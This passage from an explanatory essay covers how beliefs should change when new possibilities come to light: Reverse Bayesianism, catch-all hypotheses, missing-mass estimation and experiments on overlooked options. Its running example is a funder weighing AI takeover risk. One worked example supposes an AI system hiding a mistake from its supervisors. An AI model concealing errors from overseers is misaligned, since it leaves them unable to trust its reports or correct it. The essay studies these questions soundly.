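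Defenders of the rule can reply that "the measured speed of light is constant" was a different proposition before Einstein, so nobody changed the ratio between the same two propositions. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, and it would make the rule much less interesting. Another defence is that the funder first adds the new possibility without changing any ratios and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that this would be an odd, spontaneous kind of learning. The funder's case supports them, because no test result arrives between the two supposed steps. She has only thought of another reason why an unsafe system might pass.

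### Awareness Rigidity

The rule may hold the wrong thing fixed. Suppose that before the funder thought of a dictatorship, she considered one AI company as likely to end up far ahead of its rivals as several were to stay level. She believes a dictatorship is possible only if one company is far ahead. She now gives the dictatorship 0.2 and splits the remaining 0.8 equally between several companies staying level and one being far ahead without a dictatorship. The probability that one company is far ahead is then 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the probability that several stay level is 0.4. The ratio has changed from 1 to 1.5, though she has done nothing unreasonable.

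One thing has stayed the same, however. If she sets the dictatorship aside and supposes that the future will be either good or a takeover, the two propositions about companies are still equally likely. Steele and Stefánsson call the general version of this idea Awareness Rigidity:

P⁺(A | T*) = P(A)

T* stands for what she used to take for granted. More exactly, it is the narrowest proposition, in terms of her new possibilities, that covers every possibility she had before. Here T* is "a good future or a takeover", and 0.4/0.8 gives the original 0.5. The principle also handles the relativity example, because physicists could change their overall view of light and keep the same view of how light would behave if Newton's theory were true.

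The formula gives poor results when a discovery draws new distinctions, splitting every old possibility into finer ones. The old list still covers everything, so T* is certain and the formula reduces to P⁺(A) = P(A). The filmgoer could not become more confident of a thriller, and the funder would have to keep the probability of a good future at 0.9 after realising that unsafe systems might recognise tests.

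Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a cleaner counterexample. Someone about to watch a fair ten-pence coin being tossed believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then she learns that a few of these coins show Stonehenge instead. The coin is still fair, so heads should stay at 0.5, and a little of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge. But T* is now "heads or lion", and Awareness Rigidity requires the lion's probability given T* to remain 0.5. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, the lion's probability given T* is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

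Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a reasonable person could violate Awareness Rigidity after discovering a wholly new outcome. They doubt that any general conservative rule of this kind exists, because no clear boundary separates the credences that a discovery affects from the rest.

They do keep a restricted form of Reverse Bayesianism. The ratio between A and B stays fixed if Awareness Rigidity holds for both of them and the discovery is evidentially irrelevant to the comparison between them. Let N be the proposition that at least one of the newly noticed propositions is true. The discovery is irrelevant if N excludes both A and B, or if:

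P⁺(A | N) / P⁺(B | N) = P(A) / P(B)

The fixed ratio follows from these conditions by logic alone, so Steele and Stefánsson do not present the restricted rule as a substantive requirement of rationality. The funder can still use it as a check. A dictatorship excludes both a good future and a takeover, so it meets the irrelevance condition. She then has to ask whether she would still put the odds at nine to one, supposing that no dictatorship happens. Thinking about would-be dictators might make her notice that they would neglect some safety precautions, which raises the risk of a takeover even if none of them succeeds. In that case 0.72 and 0.08 are wrong, even if 0.2 is right for the dictatorship.

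### Which old probabilities to hold fixed

Mahtani compares the coin case with one that has the same logical form but calls for a different answer. A guest is staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and assigns a probability of 0.5 to its being the landlord and 0.5 to its being Bob, whom she believes to be the only tenant. Then it occurs to her that there may be another tenant. It is natural for her to lower both probabilities equally, so the probability that the singer is a tenant rises above 0.5. In the coin case, the probability of tails stays at 0.5 and only the probability of the lion falls.

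If the guest keeps every old ratio, the other tenant gets no probability at all, because "Bob" and "a tenant" were equally likely before and would have to remain so. Applying the rule only to possibilities that exclude each other does not help. The landlord would still have to be as likely as "Bob" and as likely as "a tenant", so those two would still be equally likely. An earlier version of Steele and Stefánsson's restriction, which relied on evidential irrelevance alone, gives the right result in the shower case but not in the coin case. It would keep heads as likely as the lion, and so give heads on a fair coin a probability below a half.

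Mahtani concludes that no plausible restriction gives the right results in every case. The right result depends on the attitudes a person is already disposed to have towards possibilities she has not thought of. For instance, the person watching the coin would have counted any unfamiliar design as tails.

The funder faces the same choice. Her 0.9 may have been her credence that humans would keep control, which she assumed would mean a good future. In that case, a dictatorship falls under human control, as Stonehenge falls under tails, and she should take all of the 0.2 from the probability of the good future.

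| Outcome | Before | Old outcomes keep their ratio | Human control stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| AI takeover | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Dictatorship | not listed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The figures differ by only 0.02, but they can lead to different decisions. If the dictatorship has the same probability whatever she does, its value cancels out, and the programme adds 0.0008 to the expected value however terrible a dictatorship would be. In the last column, the programme raises the probability of human control from 0.9 to 0.901. If a dictatorship still accounts for two-ninths of that probability, the programme adds about 0.00078 to the probability of the good future and 0.00022 to that of the dictatorship. The programme does more harm than good if a dictatorship is worth less than −3.5, on the scale where a takeover is worth 0 and a good future 1. It is debatable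 whether someone would value a dictatorship that low, but she now has to consider the question.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. A person first revises her view of what the possibilities are, then extends her credences to the revised set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can define a rule such as Reverse Bayesianism for the second. On this view, the funder would have to decide whether a dictatorship is a form of human control or a third alternative before she does any arithmetic.

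The usual arguments for conditionalisation also do not establish how probabilities should change when a new possibility comes to light. One argument is that anyone who plans to update in another way can be offered a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Steele and Stefánsson point out that a person cannot always plan for a discovery, since she may not expect one and cannot know its details in advance. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew applies the arguments for conditionalisation to new possibilities. He finds that arguments that support the same rule for new evidence support different rules for growing awareness, and concludes that rationality constrains changes of this kind much less than it constrains responses to new evidence.

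### How people revise their beliefs after a surprise

In another paper called *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people follow the rule. In the first of two experiments, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn. It held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each, but the participants were not told these numbers. They estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. Then the experimenters brought out a hidden second urn and emptied it into the first. It held 15 balls, each worth 15 tokens in some sessions and 375 in others. The participants then estimated the probabilities again.

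Some participants had heard beforehand that the urn contained "two and only two prizes", and others had heard that new balls might be added at any point. Combining these conditions with the low and high new prizes gave four groups. In three of them, the researchers found no significant change in the ratio between the old prizes. In the group that had the warning and the high prize, 61 of 100 participants shifted the ratio one way and 29 the other. This difference was significant, but the shifts were mostly very small. A Bayesian analysis favoured no change in all four groups.

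These results are averages, and only 68 of the 343 participants in the analysis kept the ratio exactly constant. The others changed it slightly, mostly in no consistent direction. The experiment was also an easy case for the rule, because participants knew that the second urn contained none of the old prizes. Adding its contents could not change how many 80s there were for every 190, so keeping the ratio constant was correct.

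The participants' first estimates show that people readily treat a list as complete. Their probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so they could have left something over for prizes they had not seen, but 327 of the 344 left exactly nothing. Even among the 193 who had heard that new balls might arrive, 182 left nothing.

In the second experiment, 174 students at Warwick Business School drew marbles from virtual urns containing two to four colours. After each of 30 draws, they estimated the probability of every colour seen so far and of any other colour. Becker and colleagues again found no systematic change in the ratios when a new colour appeared, although many participants kept a ratio constant by leaving their old estimates unchanged. About a third still expected an unseen colour after the last draw.

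When a new colour did appear, the participants tended to give it and any still-unseen colours together more probability than they had reserved for all unseen colours just before. The researchers count this as unpacking bias, the tendency to give a possibility more weight once someone spells out its parts. Some of the increase may have been reasonable, since drawing a green marble is evidence that the urn contains green marbles. If a colleague only mentioned dictatorship, the funder has no comparable evidence to justify an increase.

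The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), also reports on cases where the old situation may have been replaced altogether. People keep the old ratios between probabilities if the new world contains parts of the old one. If a change of regime is possible, they eventually abandon their old model for a completely different one. This fits Steele and Stefánsson's criticism fairly well, since old ratios are a poor guide when the surprise casts doubt on whatever produced them.

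### The newcomer's own probability

None of these rules determines how much probability the dictatorship should get. The 0.2 was the funder's own judgement, and she could have kept the nine-to-one ratio with 0.01 or 0.5. Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism doesn't determine a person's starting probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but the funder has to make such a judgement again each time she thinks of a new possibility, and she has no series of draws to check it against.

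The choice can change her decision. If she keeps the old ratios and the programme does not change the probability of a dictatorship, the earlier threshold for the catch-all applies to the dictatorship instead. If that probability is 0.01, the programme remains the better option unless it makes a dictatorship worse by more than 0.099. If it is 0.5, the programme becomes the worse option when it makes a dictatorship worse by more than 0.001.

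A catch-all, which de Canson favours, would at least limit the probability the funder could give to a new possibility. If she had reserved 0.2 for everything she had not thought of, and she keeps to that figure, she can assign at most 0.2 to the dictatorship. She would still have to decide how much of the 0.2 to assign, and she would have needed some reason to reserve that amount.

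## Assigning a probability to everything not on the list

If the funder reserves a probability of 0.2 for futures she has not thought of, she can take a dictatorship's probability from that reserve. But she also has to include this catch-all in her calculation whenever she learns something new, and she needs more than its probability to do that.

### "Something else"

*The "catch-all" factor* (Barnard, 2015) reproduces part of a debate among statisticians first published in 1962. George Barnard objected that the probabilities of hypotheses add up to one only if the list includes every possible explanation of the data, and that nobody can list them all. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, replied that anyone can complete a list by adding "something else". His example was the question of what temperature californium, a radioactive metal, melts at. It might have no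 melting point, since it could turn straight into gas or behave like glass.

Savage conceded that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague, but thought that "something else" was usually very improbable. Barnard asked in reply how probable it is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else". Nobody knows, because a hypothesis has to be well defined before it gives the data any probability.

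Abner Shimony brought the idea into the philosophy of science in 1970, as a way for scientists to stay open-minded about theories they had not yet conceived. According to *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), Shimony suggested giving numbers to the explicit hypotheses but not to the catch-all. In *The Appraisal of Theories*, Salmon (1990) credits Shimony with the name "the catchall", although Savage had already used the word.

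### The missing likelihood

Suppose the funder learns that an AI system has hidden a mistake from the people supervising it. Call this evidence E. She thinks E had a probability of 0.5 if the future will be good and 0.9 if it will end in a takeover. These figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each hypothesis. To update her credence in a takeover, she uses Bayes' theorem:

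P(takeover | E) = P(takeover) × P(E | takeover) / P(E)

The denominator is the overall probability of E, to which every row of her table contributes:

P(E) = 0.72 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.9 + 0.2 × P(E | C) = 0.432 + 0.2 × P(E | C)

She cannot finish the sum without P(E | C), and "none of the above" does not tell her what it is. Two guesses give quite different results:

| Outcome | Before E | After E, if its probability given C was 0.1 | After E, if its probability given C was 0.9 |
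|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| AI takeover | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Catch-all (C) | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

Thinking harder about C does not help much. P(E | C) is an average of the likelihoods of all the unlisted hypotheses, weighted by how probable each would be if C were true. She knows neither the likelihoods nor the weights. Salmon considers finding P(E | C) intractable in science, because it would mean predicting the future course of science.

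One of Salmon's examples shows how much an unlisted theory can matter. Copernicus's theory predicted that Venus would go through a full set of phases, as Galileo found, while Ptolemy's predicted that it would not. But if the Earth moves, the stars should appear to shift over the year. Nobody could detect a shift, so Copernicans had to suppose that the stars were enormously far away. Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun goes round the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun, predicted both the phases of Venus and the absence of a shift. Someone who had heard only of Copernicus's and Ptolemy's theories would have had Tycho's in her catch-all, with no way of knowing how well it fitted the observations.

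Salmon's solution is to compare theories only with each other. Dividing Bayes' theorem for one hypothesis by Bayes' theorem for another removes P(E), and the catch-all with it:

P(good | E) / P(takeover | E) = (0.72 × 0.5) / (0.08 × 0.9) = 5

The odds of a good future against a takeover were nine to one before E and are now five to one, whatever the value of P(E | C). Possibilities on the list can therefore be compared with each other without knowing P(E | C), but their absolute probabilities depend on it.

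That is enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but not for the funder. If the programme still removes a hundredth of the takeover risk and does not change the probability of C, it gains about 0.0016 over the listed outcomes in the middle column and 0.0012 in the last. To cancel the gain, the unlisted difference, d, would have to be below −0.036 in the middle column, but only below −0.004 in the last. If P(E | C) is 0.9, her margin for unlisted harm is no wider than before E, even though E has raised the risk that the programme addresses.

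### A very small catch-all

The likelihood of C can matter even when C has a very low probability, so Savage's remark that "something else" is usually improbable does not always justify ignoring that likelihood. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show this with an urn example in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. The urn contains 10^15 balls, and coin flips have determined which of 26 theories about them is true. Theory A has a probability of about a half, theory B about a quarter, and so on down to theory Z, with about 15 in a billion. If one of the theories from A to Y is true, one ball bears a Z and all the others bear that theory's letter. If theory Z is true, all the balls bear a Z.

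Someone draws a ball at random, and it is marked Z. If she has dropped the last few theories from the calculation as too improbable to matter, theory A's probability stays at one half, because the draw was equally unlikely under every theory she kept. If she had included every theory, theory A's probability would have fallen below one in a million, because theory Z would now be almost certain.

Fitelson and Thomason conclude that it is safe to ignore improbable theories only if some theory in the calculation makes the evidence reasonably likely, or if no omitted theory does. The funder's E meets the first condition. If she had given C a probability of only 0.01, E could not have raised it above 0.02. But after an event that had a probability of 0.001 on both of her listed outcomes, C would rise from 0.01 to 0.83 if the event had a probability of 0.5 given C, and would stay at 0.01 if the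 event was just as unlikely given C. A catch-all with a small probability is therefore least safe to ignore after an event that the listed outcomes made very unlikely, which is when she would most want to know whether her list had failed.

### Taking probability from the catch-all

When someone thinks of a new hypothesis, she can give it part of the catch-all's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* give the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes an explicit candidate for the cause of a patient's symptoms. The philosopher John Earman, in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), called this "shaving off" a theory from the catch-all. On this picture, the catch-all holds probability for theories that nobody has proposed yet, and giving some of it to a new theory doesn't change the probabilities of the existing ones.

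Earman found two faults with the idea. The first is that each new possibility leaves less probability for later ones. Suppose the funder gives each new possibility half of what remains in C. A dictatorship gets 0.1, and the next three possibilities get 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. The last of these starts with an eighth of the dictatorship's probability only because she thought of it later. Earman worried that a new theory might eventually start with so little probability that it had little chance of ever being accepted.

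Shaving off also does not adequately describe scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory may change the whole range of possibilities. One possible response is to apply Bayesian rules only between revolutions, counting any redistribution of probability from the catch-all as a revolution. In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz recounts Earman's reply that revolutions would then happen with "monotonous frequency", leaving the rules almost nothing to apply to.

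Shaving off also does not remove the need for the missing likelihood, P(E | C). If the funder thinks of a dictatorship only after learning E, the probability available to shave off is 0.04 under one guess about that likelihood and 0.29 under the other.

### Leaving the catch-all without a number

Wenmackers and Romeijn develop Shimony's suggestion into what they call open-minded Bayesianism. They insist that the catch-all has some probability, but they do not say how much. In the "vocal" version, a person writes symbols in place of the unknown numbers. Let τ be the probability of C before the evidence and x the probability of E given C. The funder's new credence in a takeover is then:

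P(takeover | E) = 0.09(1 − τ) / (0.54(1 − τ) + xτ)

Here 0.09 is the probability she would give a takeover if her list were complete (0.1) times the probability of E given a takeover (0.9), and 0.54 is the probability of E if her list is complete. The formula has no single value, but the probability of a takeover cannot exceed 0.09/0.54, or one in six, whatever τ and x are. If she fixes τ at 0.2 and leaves x open, the probability lies between about 0.11 and 0.17.

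In the "silent" version, a person doesn't give the catch-all a symbol and makes every statement conditional on the list being complete. The funder would say only that if the future is either good or a takeover, the probability of a takeover is one in six.

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate both versions with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and about 3 in 10,000 for a careless one. If she began with equal credences, a careless kitchen is now over three million times as probable as a careful one. But the result was very unlikely either way, and it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

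As with the dictatorship, conditionalisation gives her no way to account for this thought, and she has already used the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn let her take some probability from the catch-all and give the new hypothesis what it should have had at the start. She then applies the old evidence again. If all three hypotheses start out equally probable, contaminated strips end up 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend that she stay silent about the catch-all while her list seems adequate, and bring in the symbols when she adds a hypothesis.

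The funder can narrow her range for the probability of a takeover after E by thinking of a specific possibility. Suppose she assigns 0.1 of the original 0.2 to a dictatorship and decides that E had a probability of 0.6 if one was coming. Only the remaining 0.1 now has an unknown likelihood, so the same procedure gives a range of 0.12 to 0.15.

Wenmackers and Romeijn reply to Earman that the probability reserved for unlisted hypotheses cannot run low if nobody has given it a value. They admit that the worry returns once someone does, and the funder has to give it a value, or at least limit its range, to know whether unlisted harms could outweigh her gain. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) identifies another problem. Under standard conditions, a Bayesian whose list includes the true hypothesis will eventually make nearly the same predictions as that hypothesis. The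 original open-minded rules lose this guarantee because people can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit the past data too well. The paper revises the rules to restore a form of the guarantee by limiting the credit a new hypothesis gets for old evidence.

### Assuming that the list is complete

In the 1962 debate, Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian statistician, had already defended something close to the silent version. He held that a reported probability is relative only to the hypotheses anyone has suggested, and that new ideas join the list when someone thinks of them. He was willing to reserve a probability of ε for ideas nobody had suggested. Barnard replied that "choice of letter has an emotional significance," since mathematicians usually use ε for a tiny quantity, but this probability could be anything up to one.

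Barnard also objected that probabilities conditional on different lists are not comparable. The same problem arises with estimates of AI risk. Two researchers may both give a takeover a 10% probability, although one has considered only takeovers and good futures and the other has also allowed for dictatorships, wars and a large chance of something unlisted. If their figures are conditional on their lists, the researchers do not hold the same opinion about the world.

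Lindley would have accepted the same betting odds in both cases. Barnard replied that this makes sense only if one knows that the condition is true. Another participant, I. J. Good, suggested a conditional bet, in which everyone gets their stake back if the condition turns out to be false. Funding an AI safety programme is different because the programme will still have spent the money and had its effects if the future turns out to be one the funder never listed.

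### The catch-all as a model of discovery

A catch-all also offers a simple model of awareness growth, the one de Canson favours. Steele and Stefánsson show how it would apply to their tenant, whose table gets an extra column, headed with question marks, for other ways her landlord might affect her living arrangements. When she realises that the landlord might sell the flat, she splits this column into "sold" and a smaller set of unknowns.

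Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone could grasp a proposition as broad as the catch-all. This would not matter if only the person modelling the tenant used the catch-all, and recorded that she implicitly gives it a probability of zero. But Steele and Stefánsson think this only complicates the model, because they want to know how she should reason, not how her reasoning looks to someone wiser. A catch-all with a probability of zero would also have none to give to a new hypothesis, so any new hypothesis would start at zero and stay there.

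They prefer their own model, in which the only placeholder is a "subjective" catch-all for people who suspect their list has a gap. This catch-all need not cover every other possibility. If the funder's 0.2 is for political surprises, she may be able to guess how likely E would be given one, but her table would leave out any other kind of surprise. C covers everything not on the list, but it is so broad that she has little basis for guessing how likely E would be given C.

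### Exhaustive categories

It may seem that she could avoid the catch-all by choosing categories that cover everything. Either AI systems will take over or they won't, so "takeover" and "no takeover" leave nothing out. In the funder's example, the second category would have a probability of 0.92, made up of 0.72 for the good future and 0.2 for everything in C. To update on E, she now needs the probability of E given "no takeover":

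P(E | no takeover) = (0.36 + 0.2 × P(E | C)) / 0.92

This is about 0.41 if P(E | C) is 0.1 and 0.59 if it is 0.9. The probability of a takeover is then 0.16 or 0.12 respectively, the same as before. The calculation still depends on the unknown likelihood, which is now part of a category with a more familiar name.

*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) considers a more detailed version, which divides futures by features such as whether developers align AI with human aims and whether several AI projects advance together. DiGiovanni objects that each category would still need its own catch-all, because we can judge a category's value only by thinking of particular scenarios within it. A misaligned AI might use every resource it can reach for its own purposes, or it might leave people 1% of them, and nobody can list every variation in between.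 Adding features makes the categories narrower but quickly increases their number. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 categories, each of which needs a probability and a value.

Broad categories work well when there are records to base them on. A life insurer can estimate deaths from "other causes" without naming the causes, because its statistics include past deaths of that kind. Nobody has a comparable record of how civilisations fare after building superintelligence, so the funder would need some other evidence about how much is missing from her list.

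DiGiovanni's model of AI control research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are misaligned, has a final row for "every other possibility". In DiGiovanni's deliberately rough guesses, the research could change that row's probability by anything from −0.021 to 0.026. In the made-up example, a rise of only 0.002 in the probability of unlisted futures was enough to cancel the programme's gain when those futures were worth 0.5 on average.

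### What the programme does if C is true

Suppose the funder knew all the probabilities exactly. C had a probability of 0.2 before the evidence, P(E | C) was 0.1, and the programme does not affect the probability of C. After E, her total would be about 0.0016 + 0.044d, but she still would not know d. Two people could agree on every probability in her table and still disagree about d, because one expects the programme to help in the unlisted futures and the other expects it to backfire.

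She might treat the considerations she has noticed as a sample of the ones she has missed. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then realises that public sympathy for AI systems might make it easier for misaligned ones to take over. Noticing this harm might be a reason to expect others. But to use it as evidence about d, she would need to know how likely she was to notice such a harm if the catch-all contained mostly harms, and how likely if it contained mostly benefits. Her search may also have been biased, because people eager to act may notice more reasons for acting, and cautious people may notice more ways to do damage. Unless she knows how it was biased, she cannot fill in these likelihoods either.

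## Evidence on how much a list of possibilities leaves out

The funder gave her catch-all a probability of 0.2 without any data. In some fields, she could have estimated the figure from a sample. An ecologist with fifty moths in a trap can estimate, from that sample alone, how likely the next moth is to belong to a species not yet in the trap. Nobody can sample futures this way, so the funder has to rely on weaker evidence, mostly about how often people have overlooked things before.

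### Counting the kinds seen only once

The ecologist's method comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the statistician who suggested conditional bets in the 1962 debate. They developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). The Good–Turing estimate, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it, is the fraction of a sample made up of items that appear in it exactly once:

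chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose a register lists 50 incidents in which AI systems did harm, and 10 kinds of incident appear in it exactly once. The estimate is 10/50 = 0.2. This is reasonable because 40 of the incidents share their kind with another in the register, while each of the remaining 10 would have surprised someone who knew only about the other 49.

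If the funder instead set the probability of each kind of incident to its share of the 50 incidents, she would leave no probability for new kinds. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the probability of new kinds the "missing probability mass". Most participants in Becker and colleagues' urn experiment also overlooked it.

The estimate is fairly rough in a sample this small. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the estimate's worst-case average squared error as about 0.61 divided by the number of cases, so with 50 cases the typical error could be as large as 0.11. If the true figure were 0.09, the funder's programme would remain the better option unless d, the unlisted difference, fell below −0.010. If the true figure were 0.31, the threshold would be −0.002.

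These results assume that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Even then, the estimate can be badly wrong about rare kinds. If every kind in the register had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, yet a kind that accounts for one incident in a thousand has a 95% chance of being absent from a register of 50 incidents. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that, with enough data, the estimate's error does become small relative to the true value if the probabilities of rarer kinds decline in a certain regular way. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no method achieves this for every distribution.

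Looking further ahead is harder still. The related Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new kinds will turn up in a further batch of cases. If the new batch is t times as large as the old one, and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on are the numbers of kinds seen once, twice and so on, the prediction is:

new kinds ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − t⁴Φ₄ + …

Suppose the 50 incidents consist of 10 kinds seen once, 6 seen twice, 4 seen three times and 4 seen four times. For the next 50 incidents, the formula predicts 10 − 6 + 4 − 4 = 4 new kinds. For the next 100, it predicts −36, which is impossible because a count can't be negative. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the formula performs well up to t = 1 (here, the next 50 incidents) but can become unstable beyond that.

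None of these assumptions holds for the arrival of superintelligence. It has never happened, so there are no cases to count. The funder could use incidents with today's AI systems instead, but developers keep replacing those systems and fix some faults after the first accident. A register also could not include an incident that killed everyone who might have recorded it.

She would also have to decide what counts as a kind of incident, whereas ecologists can use species. The estimate would be 1 if she described the 50 incidents in so much detail that each was the only one of its kind, and 0 if she grouped them all under "an AI system did harm".

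### Lists with branches missing

Without a usable record, the funder has to judge for herself how much her list leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment, first published in 1978, that tested this kind of judgement. They showed students a diagram called a fault tree, which sorted the possible causes of a car failing to start into branches. The full version had six main branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems".

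The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, and others saw one of two versions that each lacked three branches. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities.

In the full tree, the starting system, ignition and mischief branches received probabilities of 0.195, 0.144 and 0.051, and "all other problems" received 0.078. When those three branches were removed, anyone who noticed what was missing should have added their probabilities to "all other problems", raising it to 0.468.

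| Group | Number of people | Given to "all other problems" | Should have received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, full tree | 93 | 0.078 | |
| Students, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 29 | 0.140 | 0.468 |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine | 26 | 0.227 | 0.611 |
| Mechanics, full tree | 13 | 0.060 | |
| Mechanics, no starting system, ignition or mischief | 16 | 0.215 | 0.441 |

Most of the missing probability went to the branches that remained in the tree. The battery's share rose from 0.264 to 0.432 in the first group of students with a shortened tree. Even the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, gave "all other problems" only half the probability it should have had. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. A short list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe might similarly make the total danger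 look smaller than it is.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found that the effect arose mainly because people did not think of causes they could not see. Unclear categories added to it, because people could not always tell which branch a cause belonged to. Russo and Kolzow also tested whether participants reasonably trusted that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was and found that this trust accounted for none of the effect.

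Doctors also give diagnoses less probability when a list doesn't name them. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half saw the same list with appendicitis and two other diseases added. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list, but the three added diseases and "none of the above" totalled 69% on the long one, although they covered the same possibilities. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

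This is the unpacking bias that Becker and colleagues saw in their marble experiment. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained it in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. The effect can change decisions as well as probability estimates. In another of Redelmeier and colleagues' tests, medical students read about a woman with a fever, a headache and a long-standing illness. The share who recommended a brain scan was 20% when the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% when it also mentioned four more serious conditions.

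Longer lists do not necessarily give the true probabilities. The 0.468 in the fault-tree study comes from other students' estimates for the full tree, not from the rate at which cars break down for those reasons. Naming a possibility can also make people overestimate its probability. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four prognoses that together covered every outcome. The average estimates added up to 164%, and all four were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

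The funder can still use these experiments to see how sensitive her decision is. The doctors gave the unlisted diagnoses about seven-tenths of the probability those diagnoses received when named. The students with the first shortened tree gave the missing causes three-tenths of the probability those causes received when listed. If her 0.2 is too low by the same proportions, the probability of C should be between 0.28 and 0.67, and the threshold for d moves from −0.004 to between −0.0026 and −0.0005. But she can't simply apply this correction, because its size depends on how much is missing from her list. The experimenters knew how much was missing only because they had removed the branches themselves.

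### Theories nobody had thought of

Scientists face the same problem when they ask whether their best theory is true. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that they have repeatedly accepted a theory because it explained the evidence better than any rival they could think of, when there was another good explanation that nobody had thought of yet. Scientists often accepted that other explanation later.

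Stanford's main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Darwin supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass on the parent's features to the child. In Stanford's view, it never occurred to Darwin that parent and child might resemble each other because the same inherited material shaped both. Stanford concludes that if thinkers as able as Darwin kept missing serious alternatives, today's scientists are probably missing some too, at least in theories about things that are hard to observe directly.

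The main reply is that the past is a poor guide to present-day science, because far more people now search for alternatives, with better instruments and more money. The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach points out that scientific work has grown so fast that most of it dates from after 1950, and that the most successful theories have hardly changed since then. Stanford answers that modern science may be worse at finding radical alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants reward cautious projects.

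Fahrbach's point is persuasive for chemistry, where millions of experiments could have exposed a serious gap. It is much less reassuring for the funder, because forecasts about superintelligence have no comparable record of passing tests, and the number of people working on them does not make up for that. But a missing theory does not always matter in practice. Engineers continued to design sound bridges with Newton's physics after Einstein replaced it. An unconceived possibility would undermine the case for her programme only if it changed the ranking of her options.

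### Plans that may have backfired

DiGiovanni looks for changes of that kind in the history of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Some warned early on that advanced AI might end humanity, which seemed a safe way to reduce the danger. But the warnings may have drawn attention to the technology's potential power, and so encouraged people to found the companies now building it. The warnings also added stories about misaligned AI to the text that developers train new systems on.

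In another case, telling people that farm animals are intelligent could cause more animals to suffer, even though it might seem certain to help them. People might respond by eating fewer intelligent animals and a larger number of smaller ones.

Sometimes new considerations seem to flip the sign of an action's expected value twice. For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, preventing human extinction looks harmful, because future people might cause a great deal of suffering. But some versions of an argument about cooperating with distant agents who reason in similar ways imply that preventing extinction reduces suffering after all. Faster technological progress had been good for people on the whole, then began to look dangerous because it leaves less time to make AI safe. Some researchers now argue that faster AI development might lower the total risk.

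DiGiovanni adds that discoveries more often shrink a benefit than reverse it, and that a smaller benefit may no longer outweigh a plan's downsides. If the funder found that her programme removed only half as much takeover risk as she had thought, the threshold for d would move from −0.004 to −0.002. Effective altruists have also kept finding larger groups whose interests might outweigh everything they had counted before. Many of them began with poor people, then moved on to farm animals, wild animals and the inhabitants of the far future.

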